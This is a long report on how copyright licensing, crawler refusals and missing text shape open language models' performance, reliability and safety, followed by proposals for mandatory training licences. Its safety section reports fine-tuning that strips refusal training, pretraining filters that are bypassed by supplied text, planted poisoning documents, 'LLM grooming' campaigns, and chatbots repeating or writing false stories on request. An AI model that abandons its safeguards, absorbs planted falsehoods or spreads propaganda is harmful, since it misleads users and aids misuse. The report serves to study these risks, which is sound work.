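A developer can lawfully recover some of this text, because refusing crawlers in robots.txt does not cancel a licence that the text already carries. One of the nine medical sites belongs to BioMed Central, which publishes open-access journals, and Stack Exchange licenses its users' posts for reuse. Both refuse crawlers, but the Common Pile includes Stack Exchange posts and openly licensed papers from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical research.

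*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) describes two versions of a small model trained to draw conclusions from medical evidence. The developer collected 2,657 articles, of which 1,226 had restrictive terms or no stated licence. The developer trained one version on all the articles and kept it private because the law on releasing its weights is unsettled. For this task, the developer trained the public version only on the permissively licensed articles. Both versions started from Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base, whose training text Alibaba does not publish, so the licence check covers only this final stage of training.

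Books are another source with few substitutes. In *Cloze Encounters*, Jia and Nagaraj (2025) studied six commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which they could not retrain. They tested the models on 12,916 books, about half of them in Books3. For each book, they blanked out one name in each of up to 100 short passages and asked the model to fill it in. In one passage from the children's novel *The Lightning Thief*, someone pulls his feet up onto a branch, and the model has to answer "Grover".

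Simply comparing a model's scores on books inside and outside Books3 could mislead, because the books in Books3 may be more famous. So the two researchers used the year of publication as an instrumental variable. Books3 came from a piracy site that was especially active for books published in the early 2010s, so a book from 2013 was much more likely to be in it than one from 2022. If the year affects a model's score only through Books3, the differences in score between years can be used to estimate the dataset's effect.

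By this method, a book's inclusion in Books3 raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score by 2.8 points from an average of about 12 names in 100, a relative gain of 23%. The gain was 21% for GPT-4o and 7% to 9% for Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the larger Llama model. The smaller Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, gained nothing. The effect was largest for books with few reader reviews. It was negative for the most popular books, a result Jia and Nagaraj call puzzling.

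Publication year may also exaggerate the effect of Books3, because people have had less time to write about a book from 2022, and it may have come out after a model's training ended. But the estimate could instead be too low. The researchers took the text of all 12,916 books from Library Genesis, the shadow library that Meta used for Llama, so some models may have trained on the comparison books as well.

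Sag objects to the word "performance". *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, a reply on Sag's website, argues that filling in a name from a passage is almost the same task as predicting the next token. Earlier researchers had used the same test to detect memorisation. A good score therefore shows that a model was trained on the book, but shows "almost nothing" about whether it can summarise, translate or reason. Sag accepts that Books3 had a measurable effect on recall.

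The objection rules out any claim that pirated books made GPT-4o a fifth better. The result still matters for knowledge that exists in only one place, because the models remembered obscure books best when they had trained on the full text. Whether that recall is worth paying for the text depends on the product, since only an assistant that can't look up the page, such as one that runs offline, needs to remember it.

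### Smaller languages

Norwegian has far less text on the open web than English, so a Norwegian model has fewer substitutes for a closed archive. After publishers demanded payment for AI training, Norway's culture ministry asked the National Library to measure what copyrighted works contribute to language models. For the resulting study, *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) trained 17 models of 7 billion parameters each.

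The base corpus had 40 billion words of web text, Wikipedia, program code, government reports and older books and newspapers. The extended corpus added publishers' books and newspapers, for a total of 82 billion words. The library had digitised most of these under the law that requires publishers to deposit copies, and obtained others, including paywalled articles, by agreement with media companies. The team trained one model on each corpus, for the same number of tokens. The model trained on the extended corpus did better in all nine skill groups tested, from translation to reading comprehension, by an average of 6.7%.

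The team trained the base model for another 10,000 steps on one type of text at a time to see which types helped. Newspapers alone raised the average score by 6.4% and nonfiction books by 3.2%. Fiction lowered it by 1.4%, although the model trained on novels wrote more varied prose. The tests had no storytelling category, so they could not have measured much of what a model learns from fiction.

Two features of the design probably inflate these gains. First, the extended corpus had 42 billion more words than the base corpus, but only 26 billion of them were publishers' text. Most of the rest was text in other languages that the team added to keep the proportions steady. The base model also made about three passes through its corpus during training, while the extended model made about two, so some of the benefit may come from having more varied text of any kind. Second, the models that continued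 on newspapers or books trained for about 16% longer than the base model they were compared with.

The benefit almost vanished when the team started from Mistral 7B, a model already trained mostly on English, instead of from scratch. De la Rosa and colleagues offer two explanations. A model already trained on a great deal of text may gain little from more, or Mistral may have already trained on similar text, which outsiders cannot check because Mistral did not publish its corpus. In the second case, even the version trained without the restricted text would have seen similar material. The team regrets not using a model with a public corpus.

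### Whether the loss grows with scale

There is evidence that the gap could either shrink or grow in a larger run. It could shrink because the same facts appear in more places over longer training, or grow because a model with more parameters can remember more of what appears only once.

Fan and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 to help write 1,000 multiple-choice questions about New York Times articles. After 100 billion tokens of training, the unfiltered model answered 28.9% correctly and the filtered model 27.5%. A filtered model trained on 1.7 trillion tokens more than closed that gap, reaching 30.2%, and adding the restricted news pages at the end of training left it at 30.1%. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, answered 91.7% correctly without seeing the articles, but it had helped write the questions and may have trained on the Times or on sites that repeat its reporting.

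The gain from medical pages, by contrast, grew with longer training. Adding them gave no gain on PubMedQA and 0.6 points on Pinocchio's health and science questions in the short training run, compared with 1.6 and 2.4 points in the long one. Similarly, in *Cloze Encounters*, only the larger Llama model gained from Books3. Specialist and obscure facts may therefore matter more as models grow, while common knowledge becomes easier to pick up elsewhere. The evidence for both patterns comes from very few models.

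Openly licensed text is also limited in quantity. To train Comma v0.1-2T on 2 trillion tokens, the Common Pile team repeated the mixture it had used for 1 trillion, so some sources appeared up to 16 times. The model still performed about as well as Llama 2 and other models of the same size and training length. Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, which was trained on 36 trillion tokens, scored higher on most tests. The team warns against a direct comparison because Qwen3 had 18 times the training. However, a developer who accepts only openly licensed text cannot yet get 36 trillion tokens of it.

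The Common Pile has also been used to train smaller models. *Anchored Decoding* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce copying by steering a model with a second one trained on safe text, describes the training of TinyComma, a model with 1.8 billion parameters that was first trained on 156 billion tokens from the Common Pile. TinyComma outscored the other safe models near its size but trailed Comma 7B and the models trained on unlicensed text. A second team has therefore confirmed that the corpus works, though for a model small enough that the amount of text is not yet a constraint.

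Apertus is the largest model whose training data excludes old crawls of sites that have since refused crawling. This filter removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of those in other languages, and the team trained models of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on the rest. The table compares these models, before any later training, with models from other developers, using scores from *Apertus*, the project's 2025 technical report. The last column covers regional knowledge in 44 languages.

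| Model | Corpus public? | General language tests, average | MMLU | INCLUDE (44 languages) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | Yes | 65.8 | 61.6 | 54.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Yes | 64.0 | 60.5 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 65.4 | 63.4 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | No | 64.4 | 71.9 | 53.9 |
| Apertus 70B | Yes | 67.5 | 65.2 | 57.0 |
| OLMo 2 32B | Yes | 67.7 | 71.9 | 50.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | 67.3 | 75.9 | 64.1 |
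| Qwen2.5 72B | No | 69.8 | 83.3 | 69.7 |

Apertus is within two points of Llama on MMLU at the smaller size and almost 11 points behind at the larger size. A lack of secret or licensed text cannot explain most of the larger gap, because OLMo 2 32B, from AI2, also has a public corpus and beat Apertus 70B on MMLU with fewer than half the parameters. The widening gap is therefore weak evidence that obeying refusals does more harm at larger scale. Apertus devoted about 40% of its training text to languages other than English, which helps on the last column but leaves less English for MMLU. Its team also ran out of time to work out how the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, should change with model size.

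The Apertus report compares the model with other developers' models, not with an otherwise identical one trained on the unfiltered corpus. Training that second model at 70 billion parameters would be the most direct way to settle whether the small gap that Fan and colleagues measured holds at a useful size, but it would roughly double the cost of the project.

### Whether later training makes up for it

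In the Norwegian experiment, the team used instruction tuning, which trains a model on sample requests with good answers. Both models improved after training on fewer than 5,000 examples written by research assistants, and the one without publishers' text caught up somewhat. The team infers that copyrighted text may matter less as developers assemble larger sets of such examples.

The results for Apertus suggest that weak later training can hurt performance more than missing text does. After instruction tuning, the 70-billion-parameter version solved 73.0% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, and 30.8% of a set of competition mathematics problems. Hugging Face's SmolLM3, with only 3 billion parameters, solved 89.7% and 51.8%. *Apertus* points to reinforcement learning as the likely cause. In this method, a model practises on problems whose solutions a computer can check. Apertus,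 unlike most rivals, had not used it. Purchased archives cannot explain the difference, because neither model had them.

*Swiss AI model Apertus one year on* (Ibrahim, September 2026) reported that people had downloaded Apertus more than four million times and that weaknesses on key tasks still limited its competitiveness. The project's website, *Apertus*, lists reasoning and better instruction following among the improvements in version 1.5 and says the project still respects opt-outs. If the new version closes much of the gap in mathematics and code, it will have done so without restricted text.

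Later training is less likely to restore facts. Worked examples can teach a model to use what it knows about a disease, but they contain few of the details in a medical archive. The medical gain that Fan and colleagues found came from pretraining text they added at the end.

### What the experiments imply for paid archives

Most of these experiments remove text that was already on the open web or in a pirated dataset, whereas OpenAI's contract with News Corp could add articles that no crawler reached. Removing the Times's web pages from a corpus full of republished Times articles is a poor test of what a license adds, and it could understate the value of a clean, complete archive. A developer could measure that value by training with and without a licensed archive, but no company that has bought one has published such a comparison.

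The Norwegian study comes closest to measuring this loss, because some of its newspaper text was paywalled and came directly from publishers. Its gains would probably not carry over to large English-language models. Publishers' text made up almost a third of its extended corpus, but the archives of 50 large newspapers would make up less than 0.5% of Llama 3's. Sag's scale argument rests on that small share. Losing access to a newspaper archive would therefore hurt a developer working in Norwegian or Danish more than gaining one more English newspaper would help OpenAI.

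The medical result is small and comes from a single team, but it makes the stronger case for a paid archive in English. It suggests that a scholarly publisher's journals could improve a model more than their share of the corpus implies. Microsoft's contract with Taylor & Francis and Wiley's contracts may therefore give the buyers an advantage in specialist subjects, which a test of general knowledge would not detect.

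Evidence that text is valuable can also make it harder to get. The Norwegian team had planned to publish its base corpus and models, as its agreements allowed. After it told its partners the results, some rights holders demanded that the agreements be reinterpreted, which blocked the release. The team removed the disputed newspapers, about 1 billion words, and trained new models on the rest. These performed about as well as the originals, and the team released them under a permissive licence.

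## What the difference in data means for the safety of open models

Most measured losses in performance from missing text are small, at least on general tests in English. But a model that scores well can still be unsafe. It can repeat propaganda, help someone do harm or behave in ways its developer did not intend, and outsiders may be unable to find out why. The training corpus affects all of this, and it matters more for open models because a developer cannot withdraw or correct weights that people have already downloaded.

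### Repeating false claims

Reputable news sites refuse AI crawlers far more often than misinformation sites do (60.0% against 9.1%), so a model trained on what remains might repeat more falsehoods. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues measured those rates but did not test any models. They describe how the problem could reinforce itself, with crawlers copying false stories from permissive sites, models repeating them, and pages containing the models' answers entering later corpora.

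The figures people usually cite come from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and keeps a database of false claims. Its testers put each claim to the leading chatbots as a neutral question, a question that assumes the claim is true, and a request to write the false story. NewsGuard (2025) found that ten chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier.

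The chatbots' error rate could have risen even if the web had not gotten worse. They declined to answer 31% of the prompts in August 2024 and none a year later, according to a NewsGuard summary in beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. If they had answered every prompt in 2024 and made mistakes at the same rate as on the ones they did answer, their error rate would have been 26%, so the end of refusals could explain about half of the rise. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that the chatbots had also gained web access, so some of the new errors probably came from pages they fetched while answering.

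The chatbots also differed widely. The Decoder reports error rates of 10% for Claude, 16.67% for Gemini and almost half for Perplexity, which had debunked every claim the year before. All three companies face much the same refusals from publishers, so the state of the web is unlikely to explain the difference. The audits are also small. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (January 2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten claims and found that they repeated them more than 28% of the time. The 11 included chatbots from DeepSeek and Mistral, which publish model weights, but NewsGuard tested the companies' own chatbots and included no open-data model. Its audits therefore cannot show whether Apertus or Olmo 3 repeats more falsehoods than ChatGPT.

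A more recent test had better results. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions about 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. In July 2026 they put the questions to six chatbots with web access. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, every chatbot corrected the premise. Overall, the chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time and failed less often than search engines. Most of the stories were probably too new to be in any model's training data, so the answers depended mainly on what the chatbots found online.

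Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools make more mistakes when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Wack and other researchers have also found that including fact-checking articles in the training data may greatly improve a model's answers about false claims. That finding is a better reason than the NewsGuard audits to worry about reputable sites closing off access, although fact-checks are a small part of what newspapers publish.

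### The Pravda network and gaps in coverage

In March 2025, NewsGuard warned that a Russian operation called the Pravda network was trying to manipulate chatbots. The network consists of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Meduza (2025), an independent Russian news outlet, reported NewsGuard's finding that chatbots repeated the network's narratives in 33% of their answers. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, had already suggested that the network was publishing for machines rather than people, a tactic researchers call "LLM grooming".

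Meduza quotes NewsGuard as saying that the network was infiltrating the chatbots' "retrieved data", which suggests that the falsehoods arrived through live web access rather than training. An open corpus made from web crawls still looks like an easy target for such a campaign.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) questioned the claim itself. They criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it. In April 2025 they ran their own test on ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok with 13 prompts: five from NewsGuard, three about widely debunked claims, and five that closely matched obscure stories on Pravda sites. Four copies of each chatbot answered every prompt in both Manchester and Bern, which produced 416 answers.

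Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Four of those 34 used the site to support the claim. Most of the rest warned that the story was unverified or linked it to disinformation, but about a third of them presented the Pravda sites as one side of "conflicting reports". All 34 citations came from narrow prompts, 14 from NewsGuard's and 20 from the researchers' own. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the chatbots cited Pravda where reputable outlets had published little or nothing, which is called a data void. They describe the study as preliminary and cannot fully rule out that the chatbots invented some of the false answers.

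The two explanations can both be partly right, because a campaign can fill an existing void. Lawfare describes how a false story can spread across fringe sites until AI systems that summarise the web repeat it. Voids also have more than one cause. Buying newspaper archives will not help if no reputable outlet has covered a rumour about a laboratory in Armenia. But if an outlet has debunked the rumour and blocks crawlers, a licence or a change to its robots.txt file would give the model the missing article. Alyukov and colleagues did not measure how often blocked crawlers cause a void.

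### State media in open corpora

The clearest evidence that refusals have changed the kind of news in an open corpus concerns state media. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb for pages from outlets listed in State Media Monitor, a database that rates how far governments control state and public media. It covers both independent public broadcasters such as the BBC and government-controlled outlets such as Russia's RT. Government-controlled outlets supplied 39% of the pages from listed outlets in the English crawls of 2013 and 93% in 2025.

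Much of this change happened after mid-2024, when the number of pages from independent outlets fell several-fold while the number from controlled outlets changed far less. Li and colleagues attribute the fall to independent outlets refusing crawlers. They used the database's 2025 ratings for every year, and those ratings count the US government's foreign broadcasters, including Voice of America, as controlled. With the 2022 ratings, the share still rose from 33% to 82%.

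State media made up only 0.36% of the English pages in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025. Government-controlled outlets rose from about 0.14% of all pages to 0.18%, while independent public broadcasters fell from 0.22% to 0.01%. A developer who trains on the 2025 crawls gets only slightly more government-controlled news than one who trained on the 2013 crawls, but almost no independent public broadcasting. Older crawls still contain that reporting, but it doesn't cover recent events.

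State media is a major source of text in some smaller languages. It supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian pages in FineWeb's multilingual successor, and more than half of these pages came from controlled outlets.

Modest amounts of such text can change a model's answers. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that continued the pretraining of Meta's Llama 2 on government-scripted Chinese news articles. After 6,400 articles, the model's answers to Chinese-language questions about China were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Ordinary Chinese web text moved the answers in the same direction, but less strongly. Llama 2's original corpus contained little Chinese, so a model trained on more Chinese text might change less.

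Closed models have a similar slant. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 about Chinese politics in both Chinese and English, and human judges found the Chinese answer more favourable to the government in 75.3% of comparisons. Messing, a member of the team, has since repeated the tests on current models, and all of them still gave more favourable answers in Chinese. This could be because Chinese text is more favourable to China even without state control. But across 37 countries, the less free a country's press, the more favourably models described its government in its own language.

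DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China of the nine current models Messing ranked, in both English and Chinese. One reason may be that Chinese regulations require companies to restrict politically sensitive content in their models, as *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* explains. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and their developers would still have to follow these rules if they licensed The New York Times for training.

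Open developers can also filter out propaganda. The developers of TildeOpen, a model for European languages, screened Russian-language web text by topic. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) argues that Russian law suppresses alternatives to the state's view on some subjects, so an unfiltered corpus would teach a one-sided account of them. Filtering costs much less than licensing an archive, but it cannot supply the missing independent reporting.

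### Dangerous knowledge in public weights

People who download a model's weights can run it without the filters a closed developer would use, and they can also fine-tune it, which means training it further. According to *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, usually undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. The team, from EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford, tried keeping dangerous biological knowledge out of the model from the beginning.

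The researchers used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on subjects related to biological threats. A simple program then searched the training corpus for these terms, clearing more than 90% of the documents and flagging the rest. The strict version of the filter deleted every flagged document, which removed 8.4% of the main pretraining corpus. The milder version added a second check for the last phase of training, in which a small classifier evaluated the flagged documents and kept about half of them. This check used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

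The team trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, with and without the filter. It tested them on public multiple-choice biology questions, a harmless proxy for knowledge of biological weapons. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of these questions right, so the team dropped those that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder version, where the model had to judge each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. They still matched the unfiltered model on general knowledge and common sense.

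The filtered models also resisted fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on text about biological threats for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, and the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles weakened those later safeguards but left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

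A determined attacker could go further than O'Brien and colleagues, whose fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two chips. They accept that running it for longer would add little cost, but they think good training text would be harder to get, because another team spent more than $200,000 making the documents and test questions they used. They also chose not to publish the documents that their filter removed.

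A bigger weakness is that the filter does not stop a model from using text that someone gives it. When the team supplied the abstract of a scientific paper with each question, the filtered models answered well. The team prevented this by adding circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's processing of harmful subjects, after pretraining. But none of the defences worked when the team combined fine-tuning with supplied text. Any open-weight model connected to a search engine has the same weakness, although O'Brien and colleagues point out that the user could also read the search results without the model.

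The models were small and had not been trained as chatbots, and the test questions were only a proxy for the real danger. It is therefore unclear how well the method would work on a model the size of Kimi K3. Still, the result suggests that an open developer can reduce one serious risk by removing some of the free text from its training data, without buying data.

### Whether licensed journals add to the risk

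The team built its filter partly from scientific papers, the kind of text AI companies have been buying from Taylor & Francis and Wiley. Since a few medical websites measurably raised a model's biomedical scores, a large archive of microbiology papers might also teach a model more about dangerous pathogens. No buyer appears to have published a test of this.

Much of this knowledge is available without a licence, because PubMed Central and many journals offer papers for free. The archives would mainly add papers behind paywalls, and the publishers also sell a lot of text on history, economics and other subjects unrelated to biological weapons. The extra risk therefore depends on which journals a company buys and whether it filters them, and companies disclose neither.

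Closed developers have more ways to contain the risk. They can filter an archive before training on it and then monitor users' requests for signs of misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could also leave the sensitive papers out of training and let the model look them up only for trusted users, which would keep the knowledge under the company's control. Thinking Machines, which buys licences and publishes its weights, could filter its archives but could not control what people gave the model to read after release.

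A closed model with strong biological knowledge is still a risk because its safeguards can fail. In 2025, Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training acquire or make weapons of mass destruction. By contrast, open models whose developers obey robots.txt may know slightly less about both medicine and its misuse, because health and science sites are among the most likely to block crawlers.

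### How training text shapes behaviour

Removing text works less well for behaviour than for facts. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) includes prompts for rewriting harmful text instead of deleting it. In one, a language model turns a passage into a conversation between a parent and a middle-school-age child. The parent conveys the original ideas but explains why some are sensitive, and every sentence must be safe to read on its own.

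The project also trained models on data filtered to remove harmful and toxic text. O'Brien and colleagues report that, after safety training, these models were sometimes easier to manipulate with certain prompts than models trained on unfiltered data. A second team found the same. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned several of the project's models to behave badly, those trained on filtered data did not consistently resist for longer.

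Both earlier teams suspected that a model has to understand harmful behaviour to refuse it. O'Brien and colleagues think this is true of attitudes but not of technical knowledge. Explaining a laboratory method requires exact facts that appear in few documents, so a filter can remove them. Being abusive, or agreeing to a harmful request, requires no special facts, so a model can learn to do it from almost any text. This hypothesis fits the results so far, but nobody has tested it directly.

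Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on corpora that contained different amounts of writing about AI. Models that saw more machine-written documents about AI systems behaving badly behaved worse in tests. Documents about AI systems behaving well reduced a score for misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects without eliminating them, and the models lost very little general ability.

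Any developer who can afford to pretrain a model can use this method, because a language model can write the documents. Tice and colleagues have also published their data. Licensed books and newspapers have no obvious advantage here, and they could make matters worse if most of their passages about AI are gloomy. The method is less useful against deliberate misuse of open models, since people who download the weights can fine-tune the model to behave differently.

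### Searching the corpus

Li and colleagues could count state-media pages in FineWeb because anyone can download it. Waight and colleagues had to test indirectly whether commercial models had learned from similar material. They gave each model the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of Chinese state media and checked whether it could finish them. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of these phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the wider Chinese web. The companies therefore probably trained on this material, but the test could not show how much they used, which sites it came from or whether they had tried to remove any.

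Outsiders know equally little about filters for dangerous knowledge. By August 2025, several major developers had mentioned filtering harmful content from their pretraining data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had described precisely what they removed or how well the filtering worked. The training data summaries that EU law requires are too general to show either.

AI2 has gone furthest in making a corpus searchable. Its tool OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) links a model's answers to matching passages in its training text. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, the software splits an answer into tokens and, starting at each new word, finds the longest run of tokens that appears word for word in the corpus. It then adjusts the matches so that they do not cut words in half, and discards any match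 that lies inside a longer one. In an answer about the singer Celine Dion, it matched phrases such as "Born on March 30, 1968, in".

The search uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it. Because the list is sorted, the software can find a phrase by repeatedly halving the part left to search. With ten trillion positions, this takes about 43 halvings.

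A match proves that a phrase was in the corpus, but not that the model learned it from that document. OLMoTrace can also miss a source when the wording has changed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens but fell far behind another method on snippets of more than 15. If a model rephrases a false claim, the tool may fail to find the page it came from. Researchers can still search the corpus by website or subject, as Li and colleagues did.

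Searching a corpus could also help defend against deliberate attacks. Researchers have found that a small, near-constant number of planted documents can affect a model, however large its corpus. Outsiders can look for such documents in Olmo 3's training text but not in GPT-6 Astra's. They need some idea of what to look for, though, and attackers can also study a public corpus and its rules for including pages.

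A licence can make a corpus harder to inspect. If Soofi S gives a false account of a court case, outsiders who have not bought its newspaper archive cannot check whether one of the articles caused the error. Planted falsehoods are unlikely in a newspaper archive, but newspapers make mistakes, and a model may not connect a published correction with the original story.

### What licensed news and books would change

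Licensed text would help most with reliability, and live access to it would probably help more than training on it. False stories appear every week, so whoever runs an open-weight model needs to connect it to good sources. Li and colleagues tested how sources affect accuracy, using 720 questions about disputed territories such as Crimea. Giving a model passages from Wikipedia made its answers more accurate, as measured against Wikipedia, in seven of eight settings. Passages from state media made them less accurate in eight of 16 settings and more accurate in only two. The four models were old by 2026, and the choice of standard favours Wikipedia, but the experiment suggests that an open model with poor search results can do worse than one with no search.

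Archives licensed for training would add fact-checks and independent reporting, which the newest open crawls increasingly lack. Some of the missing text can't simply be bought. Public broadcasters such as the BBC publish most of their news for free, so a developer mainly needs their permission to use it. In Uyghur or Belarusian, there may be few independent publishers to buy from. Books would help a model remember obscure facts, but they can't correct a rumour that began after they were published.

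A NewsGuard test of voice assistants comes closest to comparing assistants with and without licensed news. Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *Risky AI*, tested ChatGPT Voice, Gemini Live and Amazon's Alexa+ on 20 false claims, with three prompts for each. Gemini repeated the claim in 14 of 60 answers, ChatGPT in 13 and Alexa+ in none. When NewsGuard asked Amazon about its safeguards, an executive pointed to partnerships with the Associated Press, Reuters, The New York Times and more than 200 local newspapers. NewsGuard concluded that access to accurate news can prevent such errors.

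The result supports that conclusion only weakly. OpenAI also has many publisher deals, and ChatGPT still repeated 13 claims. Of the 27 failures, 19 came when testers asked the assistant to write a script presenting the false claim as true. An assistant can refuse that request without having been trained on newspaper articles, and the same executive said that Amazon has "comprehensive guardrails" throughout the product. The partnerships inform Alexa+'s answers, so the test would not measure the effect of training on licensed text even if the three assistants were otherwise identical.

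No developer appears to have published a safety comparison of two models that differ only in whether they trained on a licensed archive. Such a test would have both models answer questions about false claims and hazardous biology without web access, and then respond to harmful requests. The second model would need to train on an equal amount of ordinary text in place of the archive, so that both models had the same amount of training. The Soofi S team already has the licensed archive and the documented corpus needed to try this.

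## Ways to widen access to good data

A university team that wants to release a model needs permission both to train on the data and to put the weights online, where it cannot count users or collect fees. For a fully open release, it also needs permission to publish the training text. Most proposals for widening access aim to help startups, which usually keep their models on their own servers and can pay for data out of income. Only some of these proposals would also work for the university team.

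### A licence that owners cannot refuse

Under a statutory licence, anyone may use a work for a regulated fee, and the owner cannot refuse. Peukert wants one for AI training, run by a public authority or a collecting body. A developer would take out one blanket licence for copyrighted text on the web. A rate-setting body, similar to the board that sets some music royalties in the United States, would review the fee periodically, using evidence of how much each type of data improves models. Larger companies would pay more because they use more data and gain more from it. Existing collecting societies would pass the money to owners. Peukert discloses membership of two of them, VG WORT and GEMA.

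Such a body could start from experiments like the Norwegian one, in which training on newspapers improved a model's scores and training on fiction did not. If fees were based on those scores, novelists would earn nothing, even though the tests did not measure storytelling. The choice of tests would determine who earned what, so publishers and AI companies would fight over it.

Peukert does not specify what a developer that releases its model weights for free would owe. If the fee depended on the amount of text, a non-profit that trained on 15 trillion tokens could owe as much as a company that sold a model trained on the same corpus. If it depended on revenue, the non-profit would owe little or nothing.

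### India's mandatory licence

India has the most detailed government proposal. *One Nation One License One Payment* (2025), a working paper from a committee formed by the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT), would let developers train on any copyrighted work they can lawfully access, and no owner could withhold a work. A non-profit made up of owners' organisations, one for each class of work, would collect the royalties. A separate government-appointed committee would set the royalty as a percentage of a developer's gross worldwide revenue from the AI system and review it every three years. Either side could challenge the rate in court.

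Developers would pay nothing until their AI system earned money. India's electronics ministry wanted to exempt companies below a minimum revenue, but most of the committee thought this unnecessary because payments set as a percentage of revenue would be small for small companies. Companies already earning money from systems trained on protected work would also have to pay, so that newcomers would not compete against rivals who had trained for free.

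The committee did not propose a rate, but it cited an Indian case in which radio stations had to pay music owners 2% of their advertising revenue. At 2%, a startup with 500,000 customers paying $20 a month would owe $4.80 per customer each year, compared with $100 per customer for a contract the size of News Corp's. The university team would owe nothing unless its model earned revenue, so it could train on protected text and publish the weights.

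It is harder to say who owes the royalty when a company downloads those weights and sells a service built on them. If the law treats that company as the developer, small businesses that build on open models would owe a royalty that their supplier never owed. If it doesn't, a large firm could release weights for free, earn its money from advertising or cloud computing, and dispute how much of that income came from the model.

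Charging the royalty on worldwide revenue could also cause trouble if other countries copied the scheme. Twenty countries charging 2% each would take 40% of a developer's revenue. Because the royalty applies to gross revenue, a startup losing money would still owe it.

Owners could still refuse access through technical protection, which the licence would not let developers bypass. Nor would it let them read paywalled articles without paying. In its discussion of European law, DPIIT calls robots.txt a popular technological measure. If Indian courts treated it as technical protection, newspapers could still block crawlers, and X could still keep other companies from collecting its posts. A developer who had paid for access would be in a stronger position. Westlaw refused to license its headnotes to Ross, but under a law like India's, Ross could have trained on them if it had a lawful Westlaw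 subscription and paid a share of its revenue.

The proposed right covers training, so a team that wanted to publish its corpus would still need the owners' permission or a separate exception.

### Objections and delays in India

Everyone who spoke to the committee for the content industry wanted voluntary licensing, while most technology companies wanted a free exception for text and data mining. The committee rejected voluntary licensing partly because established companies already have their data, while newcomers would have to negotiate for theirs. It rejected the free exception because creators would not be paid. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's trade body, dissented and asked for an exception that copyright owners could opt out of, as in the EU.

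The Copyright Alliance (2026) objected in its submission to the committee that a blanket licence would make creators subsidise wealthy AI companies that could easily afford to buy licences directly. A percentage royalty partly addresses this, because most of the money would come from the companies with the most revenue. It does not address the complaint that owners would lose the right to refuse. Owners who could have negotiated a high price would also probably get less.

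Critics in India also question how the government reached its current position. *One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments*, a critique circulated on a mailing list, notes that in February 2024 the commerce ministry considered existing law sufficient and expected AI developers to get permission for commercial uses outside fair dealing, India's narrower counterpart to fair use. Its main legal objection is that the committee would create new rights without analysing the duties and liabilities that come with them.

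A court has since weakened the case for the licence. On 24 July 2026 Justice Amit Bansal of the Delhi High Court refused the news agency ANI an interim injunction against OpenAI, as Thyagarajan reports in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*. Bansal held, as a preliminary view on the facts of that case, that OpenAI's training was fair dealing. If that view survives, developers in India owe nothing for similar training, and a mandatory royalty would be a new cost rather than a way to avoid legal risk. Bansal also reasoned that needing licences from multiple sources would make developing a language model uneconomic. The committee's single licence would avoid that problem, so his reasoning is partly compatible with its proposal.

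The committee promised a second paper, on the copyright status of AI output, by February 2026. By early October it had not prepared one and had gone quiet, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). The mandatory licence remains a proposal.

### Other governments

Japan and Singapore favour developers more than India does. Both allow commercial text mining on lawfully accessed works, and owners cannot opt out. These exceptions may not cover every kind of AI training, but a developer who relies on one owes no fee and doesn't need to track who uses the weights.

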